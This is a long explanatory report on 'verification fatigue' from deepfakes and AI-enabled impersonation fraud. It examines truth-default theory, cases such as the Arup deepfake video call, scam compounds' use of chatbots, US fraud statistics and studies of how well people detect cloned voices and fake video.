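# Verification fatigue from deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud, and its effects on trust in online interactions

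## What verification fatigue means and how it is supposed to arise

Verification fatigue is weariness from repeatedly checking whether people, messages and recordings are genuine. It leads people to check less, check badly or avoid the interaction. Concern about it arises because AI tools can now copy a voice, a face or a style of writing well enough for a criminal to pose as a bank, an employer or a relative, and the usual advice is to check before acting. The worry is that people will tire of constant checking and either distrust genuine contacts or stop checking.

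The difficulty arises even with ordinary phone calls. A man named Ian told the British consumer organisation Which? that he had received a call from the fraud team at his bank, Barclays. He doubted the caller, so he hung up and rang the number on the back of his card. The call had been genuine. Someone had spent £120 at Sainsbury's, and the bank refunded him and cancelled the card. Two days after his new card arrived, someone else called claiming to be from Barclays. Ian assumed this call was real because the first had been. The caller asked for the one-time passcodes that the bank had texted him. Ian objected that the texts told him not to share them, but the caller replied that he already knew it was Barclays, and Ian handed them over. He hung up only when another code arrived, for a payment of more than £900.

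Lipson, in *Scam watch*, the column that printed the letter, thought the genuine call had primed him for the fake one. Her advice was to hang up and dial 159, which connects callers in Britain to their bank, and to use a different line or wait at least 15 minutes in case the fraudster was still connected. Bank of Scotland's *Scam calls* page gives customers the same number. Under this advice, customers have to confirm calls that their bank makes to them.

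Pothapala, Singh and colleagues (2026), who propose a way to authenticate callers in *BVI*, point out that the recipient of such a call has only the caller's voice and command of the script to go on, both of which are now cheap to fake. Caller ID can also mislead. A writer in the ABA Banking Journal (2025) described a fraudulent call that displayed the bank's name. The caller hung up when the writer offered to ring back using the number on the card, but even then the writer was not fully sure it had been a scam.

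### The basic terms

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. AI-enabled fraud is any deception for money or access in which AI produces or improves the voice, face, text or documents. It includes fraud without deepfakes, such as a scam email polished by a chatbot. Impersonation means posing as a particular person or organisation, or as an invented person, such as a fake suitor on a dating site. It does not require AI, and nothing in Ian's letter suggests a cloned voice.

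Verification is any step people take to establish that a person, message or recording is genuine. Ian's call to the number on his card was an out-of-band check, which means confirming a request through a separate channel already known to be genuine. If he had refused to deal with the real fraud team, that would have been a false alarm, which means treating a genuine contact as fake. How often false alarms happen depends partly on the base rate, the share of all calls or messages that are fake.

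Trust is one person's willingness to rely on another, and trustworthiness is whether the other person deserves it. Ian trusted a caller who was not trustworthy. A fall in trust is therefore a loss only where the other party was honest. Discernment is the ability to tell genuine from fake, which is different from a general readiness to believe or to doubt.

Results from lie-detection research illustrate that difference. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports the main figures from Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis of more than 200 studies. People without special training correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies, for an overall accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% by chance. So they believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the false ones, and the eight-point gap is a simple measure of their discernment. If they became ten points more suspicious of everything, they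 would believe 51% of the truths and 43% of the lies. They would catch more liars and disbelieve more honest people, but the gap would still be eight points.

### Why people normally believe one another

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, argues in his truth-default theory that people assume others are honest unless something prompts doubt. In his view, the possibility of deceit usually does not occur to them. For example, research assistants in psychology experiments often pose as fellow participants, and real participants almost never suspect them, according to Levine (2021), *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*. Detection is close to zero, far below the 54% that people reach when an experimenter has asked them to look for lies.

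Doubt therefore needs a trigger, which can be a visible motive to lie, a warning, or a direct question about honesty. The bank's text telling Ian not to share the code was a trigger, but the fraudster persuaded him to disregard it. Triggers also have limited effect. In an experiment that McCornack and Levine published in 1990, forewarning people about deception reduced their tendency to believe but did not remove it.

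Levine at first attributed this tendency to lazy or faulty thinking, but later came to see it as useful. Most people are honest most of the time, and communication could hardly function otherwise. In *When to believe lies*, Levine calls judging the truth of every incoming piece of information "an unthinkable burden". On this view, believing by default spares people the work that is supposed to cause verification fatigue.

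The benefit of suspicion depends on the base rate of lies. If *b* is the share of statements that are lies, *T* the accuracy on truths and *L* the accuracy on lies, then overall accuracy is (1 − *b*)*T* + *bL*. With half the statements false, the ordinary judge and the more suspicious one described above both score 54%. With only 5 lies in every 100 statements, the ordinary judge scores about 60%, the suspicious one about 51%, and a person who believes everything 95%. With 90 lies in every 100, the suspicious judge scores about 56%, the ordinary one about 48%, and the person who believes everything 10%. This arithmetic holds *T* and *L* fixed. It also counts every mistake equally, which is a poor assumption where one mistake can empty a savings account. In Levine's view, suspicion helps where deception is either pervasive or especially harmful, and the hard part is being suspicious in the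 right places.

People who doubt someone's honesty do best to ignore that person's manner. Levine (2022) argues in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* that confidence and friendliness are poor guides, since some liars are smooth and some honest people are awkward. He recommends paying attention to what the person says, asking whether it is plausible in context, and checking any details that can be verified. Ian's first response fits this advice well because he did not try to judge the voice.

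Not everyone accepts the theory as it stands. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (2020), Stel and colleagues induced distrust in participants, who then rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. They attributed this to participants relying more on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts the result because he thinks signs such as averted eyes or fidgeting are nearly useless, so relying on them should lower accuracy towards chance but not below it. Both sides agree that distrust makes honest people harder to recognise.

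Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether people believe others by default at all. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares truth-default theory with the adaptive lie detector account, which holds that people make informed guesses from context when a statement itself reveals little. If that is right, a growing belief that fakes are common could lower trust generally, even when nothing in a particular call prompts suspicion. People may also be less trusting online than in the settings Levine has in mind. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. But this is weaker evidence against a default if the participants knew they were judging truth, because being asked to do so is itself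 a trigger for suspicion.

### One name for several kinds of weariness

Researchers have no agreed definition of verification fatigue and no questionnaire that has been shown to measure it consistently. People use the phrase, or similar ones, for at least three experiences.

Verification fatigue can mean the weariness of checking others, which Ian would feel if he had to ring his bank back every week. It can also mean the weariness of proving one's own identity. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people who use government services in the United States, found that repeated identity checks turned a one-time chore into an ongoing burden. One participant had to present documents and answer verification questions on every call and visit to the Social Security Administration, even after it had approved her case. The two kinds of fatigue are connected because an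 organisation that fears impostors will ask its genuine customers for more proof.

The remaining sense is fatigue from checking AI outputs. Fortune (2026) reported on a Boston Consulting Group workplace study in which heavy oversight of AI was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. *Verification exhaustion* (Ehstand, 2026), the closest thing to a dictionary entry, defines that term as cognitive fatigue from having to validate AI outputs, but it comes from a self-published glossary by a single author, who marks the entry as "Inferred". A worker correcting a chatbot's errors is not dealing with an impostor and need not suspect anyone of bad faith. The other two kinds of fatigue arise from impersonation fraud, and "verification fatigue" from here on refers only to those.

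The best-studied related concept is security fatigue. *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly*, a 2016 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as weariness or reluctance to deal with computer security. Passwords and updates are typical irritants. Unlike changing a password, verifying a caller is socially awkward, because it means expressing disbelief to someone who may well be honest. Findings about security fatigue are therefore suggestive, but they cannot replace research on verification fatigue itself.

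Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, describes "reality fatigue", in which people who repeatedly encounter realistic fabrications withdraw from civic life and the news. He also proposes measuring "verification load", the resources and friction needed to authenticate claims, including the burden on honest people who come under suspicion. Load and fatigue are different quantities. A bank could double the number of checks without tiring anyone if each took a second, and a single humiliating check might put a customer off permanently.

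### The causal claim, link by link

The claim that AI impersonation produces verification fatigue is really a chain of five claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

1. AI increases the amount of impersonation that people meet. Evidence against this would be a flat rate of attempts while cloning tools spread, or equal growth in frauds that make no use of AI.

2. People fail to recognise the fakes by looking and listening. This would be wrong if people going about their business, with nobody prompting them to look for fakes, reliably told cloned voices and faces from real ones.

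3. Doubt spreads from fakes to genuine people and messages. A cybersecurity expert in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* put the idea briefly: "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything." *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, treats this as a harm separate from being fooled, and uses the term "perceived deepfake" for genuine material that people take to be fake. (Those who profit by encouraging the mistake collect what scholars call the liar's dividend.) The link would fail if people exposed to deepfakes, or to warnings about them, rejected more fakes and went on accepting genuine messages as before. That would be a gain in discernment.

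4. Repeated checking wears people down. It would count against this if frequent checkers were no wearier than people who seldom check, or if checking became quicker and easier with practice. Weariness might also have another source. *Signal, Noise, and Burnout* (2025), a study of how voters verify information, hypothesises that people already tired of the news feel less able to verify anything. There the fatigue comes first and the trouble with checking follows.

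5. Weary people change what they do: they check less, check carelessly or stay away. The link would break if tired people complained but checked as much as ever, or if those who skip checks had skipped them from the start.

That last possibility is plausible. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on fraud by text message, describes a user study of VeriSMS, a system that lets patients confirm that a text really came from their healthcare provider. Most users would not call to verify every message, some would call only when suspicious, and others would not call at all. They seem to have decided, without being worn down first, that the risk did not justify the bother of calling. This differs from fatigue and calls for a different remedy. Ian's second call is similar. As far as his letter shows, he had made only one check, and he relied on its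 result for too long.

Doubt can also change people's behaviour without tiring them. Someone who never answers calls from unknown numbers may be cautious rather than tired. To show fatigue, researchers would have to find that the same person checks less often or less well as the number of checks grows, and that tiredness explains the decline better than a changed view of the risk does.

### Two opposite outcomes

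Even if all five links in the chain hold, they do not determine how people will respond. A person tired of checking can treat every unexpected contact as fake or accept each one as real. Ferrara describes the corresponding dangers for whole societies as cynicism, where people believe nothing, including true evidence, and credulity, where they believe convincing fabrications. Both responses save an individual the effort of checking, but they cause different harm. Blanket distrust produces more false alarms, so the real fraud team cannot get through, while careless acceptance allows impostors to succeed.

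Whether a tired person becomes too suspicious or too trusting probably depends on which takes less effort in the situation. Ignoring an unknown number takes no effort. Refusing an urgent request from one's manager is awkward, so a tired employee may find it easier to comply. The same person could therefore be too suspicious at home and too trusting at work on the same day.

The theory of verification fatigue is harder to test because both more trust and less trust can count as confirming it. Its supporters therefore need to specify in advance which outcome they expect, from whom and in what setting. Average trust in a survey may also barely change if half of a group starts refusing everything and the other half starts accepting everything, even though nobody in the group is telling genuine from fake any longer. A useful study has to follow the same people over time and record separately how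 they treat genuine contacts and fake ones.

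## How AI impersonation fraud works and how common it is

Criminals posed as banks, bosses and relatives long before AI. The argument that AI-enabled fraud causes verification fatigue depends first on the claim that AI has increased the amount of impersonation people encounter. This section examines which parts of a scam AI makes cheaper or more convincing, and then what official counts and surveys can show about that claim.

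### From choosing a target to collecting the money

In an impersonation scam, the criminal usually chooses a target, builds a false identity, makes contact, applies pressure and then takes payment. AI helps more at some of these stages than at others.

Fraudsters choose targets largely by discarding unpromising people. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone builds a friendship or romance online over several weeks and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Workers send opening messages in bulk and ask whoever replies about their job, family and savings. They drop people who have little money, rarely answer or keep voicing doubts, because weeks of conversation take a lot of labour. If AI makes that conversation cheaper, criminals can afford to pursue people they would once have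 dropped. AI also makes personalised approaches cheaper. Using an economic model, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimated that AI could increase the profitability of phishing (messages that trick people into giving up money or information) by up to 50 times.

Impersonating a particular person on the phone used to require skill at mimicry. Software can now copy a voice from less than 30 seconds of recorded speech, according to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a review that lists voice-cloning frauds going back to 2019. That year, a British energy subsidiary lost $243,000 after fraudsters used a fake of its German chief executive's voice to press for an urgent supplier payment.

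The main change at the contact stage is that chatbots let scam workers write fluently in languages they do not speak, so clumsy grammar is no longer much of a warning sign. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of American adults, found that half of the scams involved at least two means of communication, such as a phone call followed by texts.

Scammers pressure their targets with authority, fear, urgency and secrecy, none of which requires AI. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) includes a five-stage script drawn from real phone scams, in which the caller poses as a prosecutor and accuses the target of involvement in a criminal case. Such callers leave the victim less time and fewer channels for checking, which Ashraf (2026) calls "decision compression" in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*. His eight-stage model is a proposal illustrated with a single case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.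 It does explain why people who know they should check may still not do so, since hanging up on a supposed prosecutor, for instance, feels dangerous.

AI probably changes the payment stage of fraud least. Criminals still need accounts to receive the money and ways to move it before anyone freezes it. AI can help them forge the identity documents that banks ask for, but the transfer is usually ordinary. Among victims in the Gallup survey who sent money themselves, 42% used a payment app and 31% used a credit or debit card.

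### The Arup video call

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The message said that a secret transaction had to be carried out, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee was suspicious at first, but then he joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and several other colleagues. Their familiar faces and voices reassured him, Dezeen reports. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million.

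He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain (Prakash, 2024). Police received a report on 29 January, after the money had gone (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Police announced the case in early February without naming the company. In May, Arup identified itself as the victim, confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images, and said that none of its internal systems had been compromised. Police said the criminals made the fakes from publicly available video and audio, according to a Hong Kong broadcaster cited by Business Insider India. Ashraf describes the footage as pre-recorded, which would mean that the criminals did not need fakes that could hold a conversation.

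Most of this fraud was not new. A message from a senior executive, secrecy and a request for a transfer are typical of business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier by email to divert a company's payments. The new element was the meeting faked with AI. The employee was having doubts when it took place, but he seems to have treated it as a check, and it removed them.

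Ashraf classifies this as a case of same-day pressure, in which stopping the call to verify the participants would have seemed unprofessional. That may explain the first transfer. But the payments continued for a week, during which the employee could have contacted London, as he eventually did. The demand for secrecy probably held him back more than time pressure did.

### Emergency calls, with and without a cloned voice

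Some scammers phone a parent or grandparent and pose as a relative in trouble who needs money at once. The FBI calls these distress scams, or grandparent scams, and its 2025 figures include cases in which criminals cloned the relative's voice. The weakest part of the older scam was the caller's voice, because the scammer had to hope that a bad line and the listener's worry would hide that it was a stranger's. Cloning replaces that voice with an imitation of the relative's.

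*The AI Fraud Factory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an experiment on how persuasive such calls are. Heiding and colleagues presented 4,100 American adults with recordings or transcripts of scam calls, some voiced by AI and some by people. Across five types of scam, 16.5% complied. For the call from a relative in distress, up to 36% said they would or might comply. Some of the synthetic voices were about as persuasive as the human ones. These were survey answers, so they measure what people thought they would do. Compliance with real calls could be higher if people believe a grandchild is in a police cell, or lower because they would lose real money.

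A similar call can succeed without imitating anyone the victim knows. Gallup interviewed a woman who had posted online in 2025 that two of her cats were missing. A caller claiming to be from the sheriff's department transferred her to a supposed emergency vet, who said that one of the cats needed surgery costing about $780. She asked questions, and each answer made her less doubtful. Her husband then called the city police, who told him it was a scam. Nothing in her account suggests that the callers used AI. They had her post to work from, and she didn't know what the vet should sound like.

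### Scam compounds and their use of AI

Much of this fraud now happens on an industrial scale. Criminal syndicates run scam operations in Southeast Asia, often from guarded compounds, according to a Reuters report on a United Nations study (McPherson, 2026). UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime and justice research institute, cites an estimate that at least 300,000 people work in the industry, many of them trafficked. INTERPOL (2026) says similar scam centres now exist worldwide.

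Gressel and colleagues provide the closest look inside scam operations, based on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom had been trafficked, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The insiders described something like a call centre, with a human resources department, training, scripts and quotas, except that managers enforce the quotas with threats and violence. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% of the workers found targets and built up their trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. The 87% figure comes from staffing data for that division alone, though it is often presented as a fact about scam labour in general.

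The researchers asked about AI in 34 of the interviews, held from late 2024 into 2025, and all 34 interviewees said that workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers had it rewrite rough drafts to sound like an educated professional, translate messages and write replies based on the conversation so far. At least three quarters of interviewees reported that workers also used synthetic faces and voices. Typically, a worker made a short video call with a swapped face to convince the victim that the person in the photographs existed.

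Fewer than 35% of interviewees described trials of full automation, such as one worker using a chatbot to keep several conversations going at once. Insiders said that trafficked labour still cost less than paying for AI by the message. Managers also kept the final stage for experienced people, since a mistake there could waste weeks of preparation. According to SmarterArticles, Eric Huber, who tracks criminal groups for TD Bank, made a similar point at a security conference in August 2026. He showed software that suggests replies, clones voices and translates, and said that such tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than replace that person.

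Cost may not hold automation back for long. Heiding's team estimated what a phone scam would earn if run by a person paid the average American wage of $34.55 an hour and making 12 five-minute calls an hour. They assumed that only 0.6% of the people persuaded would go on to pay, and that each would lose $450. The human caller would then lose about $27 an hour, while some AI callers would make a profit. At the overall compliance rate of 16.5%, a call brings in about 45 cents on average, so an AI call has to cost less than that to be profitable. The estimate is more relevant to a lone criminal in a rich country than to a scam compound, where workers are paid little or nothing.

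Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could build a victim's trust. They asked 22 volunteers to exchange texts for a week with two partners, a chatbot and a person, and let them believe that both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The chatbot persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human partner 18% (about four). The human partners recommended a different app from the chatbot, and they were university employees with six hours of training, so a practised criminal might have done better. Even so, after a week of friendly conversation, volunteers reported more trust in the chatbot than in the person.

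### What the American counts measure

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports of online crime from the public, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (about 2.2%) were related to AI, with losses of about $893 million (about 4.3%). According to PPC Land, analysts applied the AI label only when the person complaining had mentioned AI. The FBI did not count AI-related complaints before 2025, so the figures can't show whether they are increasing.

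The share varies a good deal by type of fraud. In the table, the AI-related losses come from PPC Land and the totals from an FBI summary.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3 billion | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |
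| Confidence and romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | $19 million | $1.3 billion | 1.4% |
| Employment | almost $13 million | $363 million | about 3.5% |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20.877 billion | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of AI-related losses, which explains why AI's share of losses is higher than its share of complaints. The 4,356 investment complaints that mentioned AI averaged about $145,000 each. The other 18,000 or so AI-related complaints averaged about $14,500, less than the $20,700 average for all complaints, including those that didn't mention AI. Losses from distress calls with cloned voices, perhaps the most feared use of the technology, came to a little over $5 million, or roughly one dollar in every 4,000 lost across all complaints.

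The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also collects consumer reports and counts impersonation scams directly, but it does not separate out those that used AI. People reported to the FTC that they lost $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, out of about $16 billion lost to all fraud. Criminals posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion, with the largest losses going to those posing as banks, and criminals posing as government agencies took about $920 million. Because victims can report to both the FTC and the FBI, adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

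Both agencies depend on victims coming forward. Gallup avoided that problem by surveying 5,173 randomly chosen adults in January and February 2026. It defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, so a stolen card number did not count unless someone had tricked the owner. In the survey, 5.8% said they had been scammed in 2025, equivalent to about 15 million adults. Gallup multiplied that share by the adult population (267 million) and the average loss ($4,371) to estimate total losses of about $68 billion.

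That total is very uncertain. Half of the scams cost $500 or less, and a few very large losses pull up the average, so the 95% confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Even the lower figure is about twice what people reported to the FTC. Victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement about only 13% of the scams. Dividing the official losses by 13% would overstate the true total, though, because people report large losses more readily. They reported 20% of scams costing $2,000 or more and 3% of those under $125.

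Gallup also asked 472 people whose household had lost money to a scam in 2025 whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake, and 12% said it had. The margin of error is about five points, so the share of all such people who would say this could be anywhere from about 7% to 17%. The figure is higher than the FBI's 2.2% partly because Gallup asked every respondent about AI, whereas the FBI's count depends on people mentioning it themselves. The 12% is a share of scams, not of money lost, so it does not mean that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans 12% of the $68 billion.

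### How often people meet a suspected scam

Attempted scams matter more for verification fatigue than losses do, because people have to judge every suspicious message, including those that cause no loss. Surveys seem to disagree about how common these attempts are. Gallup found that 41% of adults faced an attempted scam at least once a day in 2025. AP-NORC (2026), a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, put the figure at 58% in a February 2026 poll of 1,133 adults.

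The 17-point gap is too large to be sampling error and probably comes from the wording of the questions. AP-NORC asked a single question about how often people received "text messages, phone calls, emails, online messages, or online advertisements" that they suspected were scams. Gallup asked about each channel separately and used each person's most frequent answer. Someone who gets a suspicious text on Mondays and Thursdays, an email on Tuesdays and Fridays, and a call on the other days should answer "daily" to AP-NORC, but Gallup would count them as contacted a few times a week. AP-NORC also named online advertisements, which many people see every day, while Gallup's examples were a text, call or email meant to steal money, a fake website and a fake item for sale.

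An earlier survey fits this explanation. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 9,397 adults, with results reported in *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025). Pew too asked about each channel separately, and only about attempts to get personal information. In that survey, 31% reported daily scam calls, 28% daily scam emails, 20% daily scam texts and 11% daily scam messages on social media.

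All three surveys count suspected fraud, so they include genuine bank calls that customers mistook for fraud and miss fakes that nobody noticed. If Ian had hung up on the real Barclays fraud team and never rung back, he could have reported the call in good faith as a scam attempt. A rise in these figures could therefore mean more fraud, more distrust or both, and researchers cannot use them alone to show that fraud has caused distrust.

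Most of the scams people notice don't require a cloned voice. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 58% of those who had received suspected scams had seen ones about parcel deliveries, and 53% had seen ones about banks, loans or credit cards. Only 14% had encountered someone impersonating a friend or relative, with the share at 21% among people aged 60 or over and 6% among those under 30.

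In the 2025 Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 68% of respondents nevertheless said that AI would make online scams and attacks more common, while 4% said less common, 8% expected no difference and the rest were unsure. These expectations may affect how readily people doubt one another, but they are not evidence of how much fraud occurs.

### Losses outside the United States

The largest official estimate from elsewhere comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which put 2025 scam losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion, McPherson reports. That is at least three times the estimate for 2023, according to Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026). The same article reports more than 13,900 cases in Singapore in the first part of 2026, with losses of over $275 million, apparently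 in Singapore dollars.

INTERPOL cites "one estimate" of $442 billion lost to financial fraud worldwide in 2025 and warns that under-reporting makes such losses hard to calculate, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. These totals cover all types of fraud, and none of them shows how much involved AI.

### Why AI's share could be higher or lower

Many victims cannot tell that AI was involved, because a message that a chatbot has polished looks like any other well-written message. The FBI concludes from its investment fraud figures that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Some victims do not know that they are being defrauded at all. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people whom it had identified as targets of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and PPC Land reports that 78% of them were unaware of the scam.

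The undercount could be large. Victims reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and the FBI attributes much of this fraud to Southeast Asian groups that use forced labour. If compounds like those in the interviews took even half of that money, AI played some part in $3.6 billion of losses, about four times the FBI's figure for all AI-related complaints. This is only an illustration, since 34 interviewees cannot represent the whole industry.

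It is just as easy to attribute fraud to AI when none was used. Someone deceived by a skilled human caller may prefer to believe that a machine did it, or may have read so much about voice cloning that it seems the obvious explanation. The FBI's rule could also pick up complaints that mention AI for a different reason. For example, a victim of a bogus "AI trading" scheme would naturally mention AI, even if a person wrote the whole pitch.

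Organisations can also mistake total scam losses for losses from AI-enabled scams. OECD's *AI-Driven Scam Gangs Cause $88 Billion in Losses Across Asia-Pacific* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the UN's regional total to operations that used AI. The $88 billion was the low end of the UN's estimate for all scams, with or without AI. The UN report does describe syndicates using generative AI and deepfakes, as Fortune (2026) reported.

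Estimates of how common AI fraud is also depend on what counts as AI involvement. A broad definition would include a scam in which a trafficked worker used a chatbot to correct a sentence. Judging by the evidence from the compounds, a count on that basis would probably be high. The number of scams that would have failed without AI could be far lower, since syndicates ran romance-baiting on scripts and human labour before they adopted chatbots. That number is much harder to determine, and no agency or survey has tried.

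### Growth claims and forecasts

The most quoted forecast comes from the consulting firm Deloitte, which predicted in 2024 that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Its growth rate of 32% a year implies about $21.4 billion for 2025, very close to the $20.877 billion that Americans reported to the FBI for internet crime of every kind. The forecast has therefore predicted total losses well so far, but it is a poor guide to losses from AI, because complaints mentioning AI accounted for less than a twentieth of the reported sum. Deloitte built the forecast by scoring each of the FBI's 26 types of fraud for AI risk and assuming growth rates, so AI's influence was an input to the calculation. Deloitte's less-quoted conservative scenario was about $22 billion, as Biometric Update pointed out.

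It looks doubtful that AI-enabled email fraud alone will cost $11.5 billion by 2027, as Deloitte estimated it could if criminals adopted the technology aggressively. Deloitte put losses from business email compromise at about $2.7 billion in 2022. The FBI total for 2025 was $3 billion, an increase of about 11% in three years. Fluent machine-written text and AI impersonations of executives should make email fraud against companies one of the first kinds to increase, but so far it has grown slowly. Perhaps companies improved their defences at the same time, in which case AI may have kept losses from falling.

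Percentage increases are even harder to use without a starting number. Deloitte repeats a claim that deepfake incidents in financial technology rose by 700% in 2023, which could mean a rise from one case to eight or from 10,000 to 80,000. Figures like this often come from firms that sell identity checks and count what their own systems flag, so they can rise because a firm has gained customers or improved its software. For comparison, complaints to the FBI rose by about 17% from 2024 to 2025, and the FTC reports that imposter losses grew by nearly 20%. INTERPOL states that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. This is plausible, given how much labour a chatbot can save, but the announcement does not explain how the figure was measured, and profit per scam does not show how many scams there are.

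### How much of the problem is new

Imposter scams topped the FTC's list every year from 2017 to 2025, starting before cheap voice cloning and chatbots were available. Complaints to the FBI rose from 288,000 in 2015 to over a million in 2025, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. Reports of criminals posing as the government rose by 40% in 2025. The FTC attributes this partly to texts about unpaid road tolls, which can be written without AI.

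Losses have recently grown most in investment fraud, where they rose by 89% in two years, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. AI-related complaints are also concentrated there, so AI may well have contributed. But the syndicates behind much of this fraud also used forced labour and could easily collect money through cryptocurrency. The existing data are not enough to separate the effects of these causes.

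The evidence therefore only partly supports the first link in the chain. About half of American adults face suspected impersonation daily, but most of it looks like older forms of impersonation, and nobody has shown that AI is the main reason for the volume. There is better evidence that AI makes individual deceptions more convincing. Criminals can now fake a video call, which used to be a reasonable way to confirm that a colleague or an online friend was real.

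## Why looking and listening no longer settle who is real

Better fakes matter only if people fail to notice them. Researchers usually test this by giving people a mixture of genuine and AI-made clips and asking which are which. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.9% to 62.1%, so participants may have done no better than chance. Average accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, but the intervals were so wide (38% to 83% for audio) that this ranking means little.

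That average is now mostly out of date, because the papers behind it tested fakes from 2024 or earlier. Scores also depend heavily on which fakes the researchers choose. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people scored 75.3% on clips that included some with obvious stylistic changes.

### Cloned voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 Americans from recordings of just two responses each. In one of two tests, 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

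In the other test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" for 83% of the pairs. This task is closer to what a scam target has to decide, since a parent who picks up the phone wonders whether the caller is their son, and probably not whether software produced the voice.

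When the listeners heard two real people with similar voices, the median listener answered "same person" for only 11% of the pairs, so they weren't simply saying yes to everything. The gap between 11% and 83% roughly shows how much cloning adds to the old grandparent scam. It probably overstates the difference, because a human impostor would try to sound like the relative, and these speakers weren't imitating anyone.

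Speech from newer kinds of voice software is harder to detect. In the largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 participants made 35,532 judgments of speech from 138 systems. Their accuracy was between 61.3% and 65.9% for commercial systems and those built like large language models, but about 76% for older designs. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 listeners to mark the parts of a recording that sounded synthetic. When the whole recording was synthetic, the listeners did worse than chance. The sample was small and the task unusual, but people do seem inclined to judge cloned voices as human. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports the same tendency.

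### Faces, video and text

People cannot reliably recognise fake faces, even those made with older technology. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, showed 200 still faces to each of 2,203 psychology students. Half were fakes made with StyleGAN2, an image generator that is several years old. The students judged 67% of the real faces and 69% of the fake ones to be real, so they did about as well as guessing. Another 1,901 students did better with ten-second videos, correctly identifying 75% of the real ones and 50% of the fakes. The fake videos also came from an older collection, made with methods such as face-swapping.

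In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the newest video generators change the result. They showed an estimated 118 student volunteers silent five-second clips of people speaking. The students caught 74.5% of the fakes in an older collection but only 52.6% of those from seven generators released in 2025 and 2026. They recognised about 76% of the real clips in both collections, so carelessness or a different group of participants does not explain the drop. The hardest fakes to spot came from LTX 2.3, which made its clips by animating a frame from a real video. Students could not tell these clips from real ones, labelling 25.2% of them fake compared with 24.0% of the real clips.

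How well people tell real video from fake also depends on its subject. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people judged 36 silent clips of films, historical scenes and nature. They were right 60% of the time overall but only 43% of the time on clips generated from a written description, and they accepted only 48% of the genuine nature footage as real. Participants called about 46% of the clips AI-generated when half of them were, so the averages don't support the paper's conclusion that people in general tend to assume videos are synthetic. That suspicion seems to have been specific to the nature footage.

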